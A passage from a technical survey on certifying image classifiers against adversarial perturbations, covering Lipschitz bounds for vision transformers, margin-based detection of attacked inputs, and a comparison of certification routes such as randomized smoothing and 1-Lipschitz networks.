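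| Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Lipschitz bound | Margin needed | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 63.0% | 57.9% | 10.9 | 2.2 | 21.7% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 72.6% | 67.2% | 13.6 | 2.7 | 17.3% |
| ViT-Small | 74.2% | 69.2% | 72.9 | 14.6 | 0% |
| ViT-Base | 78.8% | 73.2% | 1,720 | 343 | 0% |
| ViT-Large | 82.6% | 77.8% | 1.7 billion | 340 million | 0% |

ViT-Tiny's bound was about $2 \times 10^{27}$ after the change of attention, so the reduction is enormous, but only the two smallest of the 14 models had any certified accuracy. The method estimates spectral norms by power iteration, so an auditor should recompute the bounds before trusting those two results. As with an exported checkpoint, further fine-tuning with a standard optimizer can make the bound grow again.

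### Refusing suspicious inputs

A system that may refuse to answer can use a weaker guarantee. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, leave the classifier unchanged and try to reject attacked images. Suppose an attack of length at most $\varepsilon$ changes the prediction for an image $x$. The old class's lead over the new one has to fall from at least $m(x)$ to minus the new margin. In a network with Lipschitz constant $L$, the attacked image $x'$ therefore satisfies

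$$m(x') \le \sqrt2\,L\varepsilon - m(x).$$

Rejecting every input with a margin of $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$ or less catches all such attacks. In a 1-Lipschitz network, these are the inputs with a certified radius of $\varepsilon$ or less.

For an ordinary network, the global bound would set the threshold so high that the system would reject almost everything, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant near each input. On CIFAR-10, with an ordinary VGG16 network, their detectors rejected every successful attack tested, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of them. Whether the proof covers a particular attack depends on the original clean image, which the deployed system doesn't have, so it can't identify which rejections are proven.

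False alarms are the other difficulty. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, one detector rejected 93.6% of clean images, but this rate fell to 32.2% after the classifier was adversarially trained. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on a vision transformer, the rate was 3.6%. Detection ran 9 to 20 times faster than smoothing on ImageNet. The detector needs no training of its own, but its false alarm rate and the share of attacks covered by a proof have to be measured again after fine-tuning.

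### Comparing the routes

| Route | Guarantee | Work per certified prediction | Largest networks certified | Work after an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in 1-Lipschitz layers | Certain, apart from numerical errors | One pass | Two billion parameters on ImageNet | Check the norms and recompute the margins |
| Randomized smoothing | Holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9% | Usually 1,000 to 100,000 passes | Large pretrained transformers on ImageNet | Sample the votes again |
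| Formal verification | Certain, apart from numerical errors | A solver run, with exponential worst-case time | Much smaller networks | Prove each prediction again, reusing limits from frozen layers |
| Bound added later, as in CertViT | Certain if every norm is a true upper bound | One pass | The smallest vision transformers | Shrink the bound again, then recompute norms and margins |

Smoothing has the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet. At a radius of 1, the adapter of Deng and colleagues reached 65.1%, while the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained for that radius reached 22.4%. The comparison is inexact because Deng and colleagues tested only 500 images, and Euclidean distances are comparable only for images of the same size. Still, a gap of more than 40 points is too large to be sampling error. Smoothing can use the best pretrained features available, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network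 has to learn its features under that constraint.

On CIFAR-10 the routes are closer. DiffSmooth certified 62.8% of images at a radius of 0.5, and LipNeXt certified 55.8% at 0.424.

Smoothing is more accurate than a 1-Lipschitz network but requires far more computation, both after each update and in use. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, certifying 1,000 images a day takes ten million passes through the network. That may be acceptable for medical scans that a hospital processes overnight, but not for a camera that needs an answer within milliseconds. A system with such a time limit needs a certificate from a single pass, so a 1-Lipschitz network is more practical even though it certifies fewer images.
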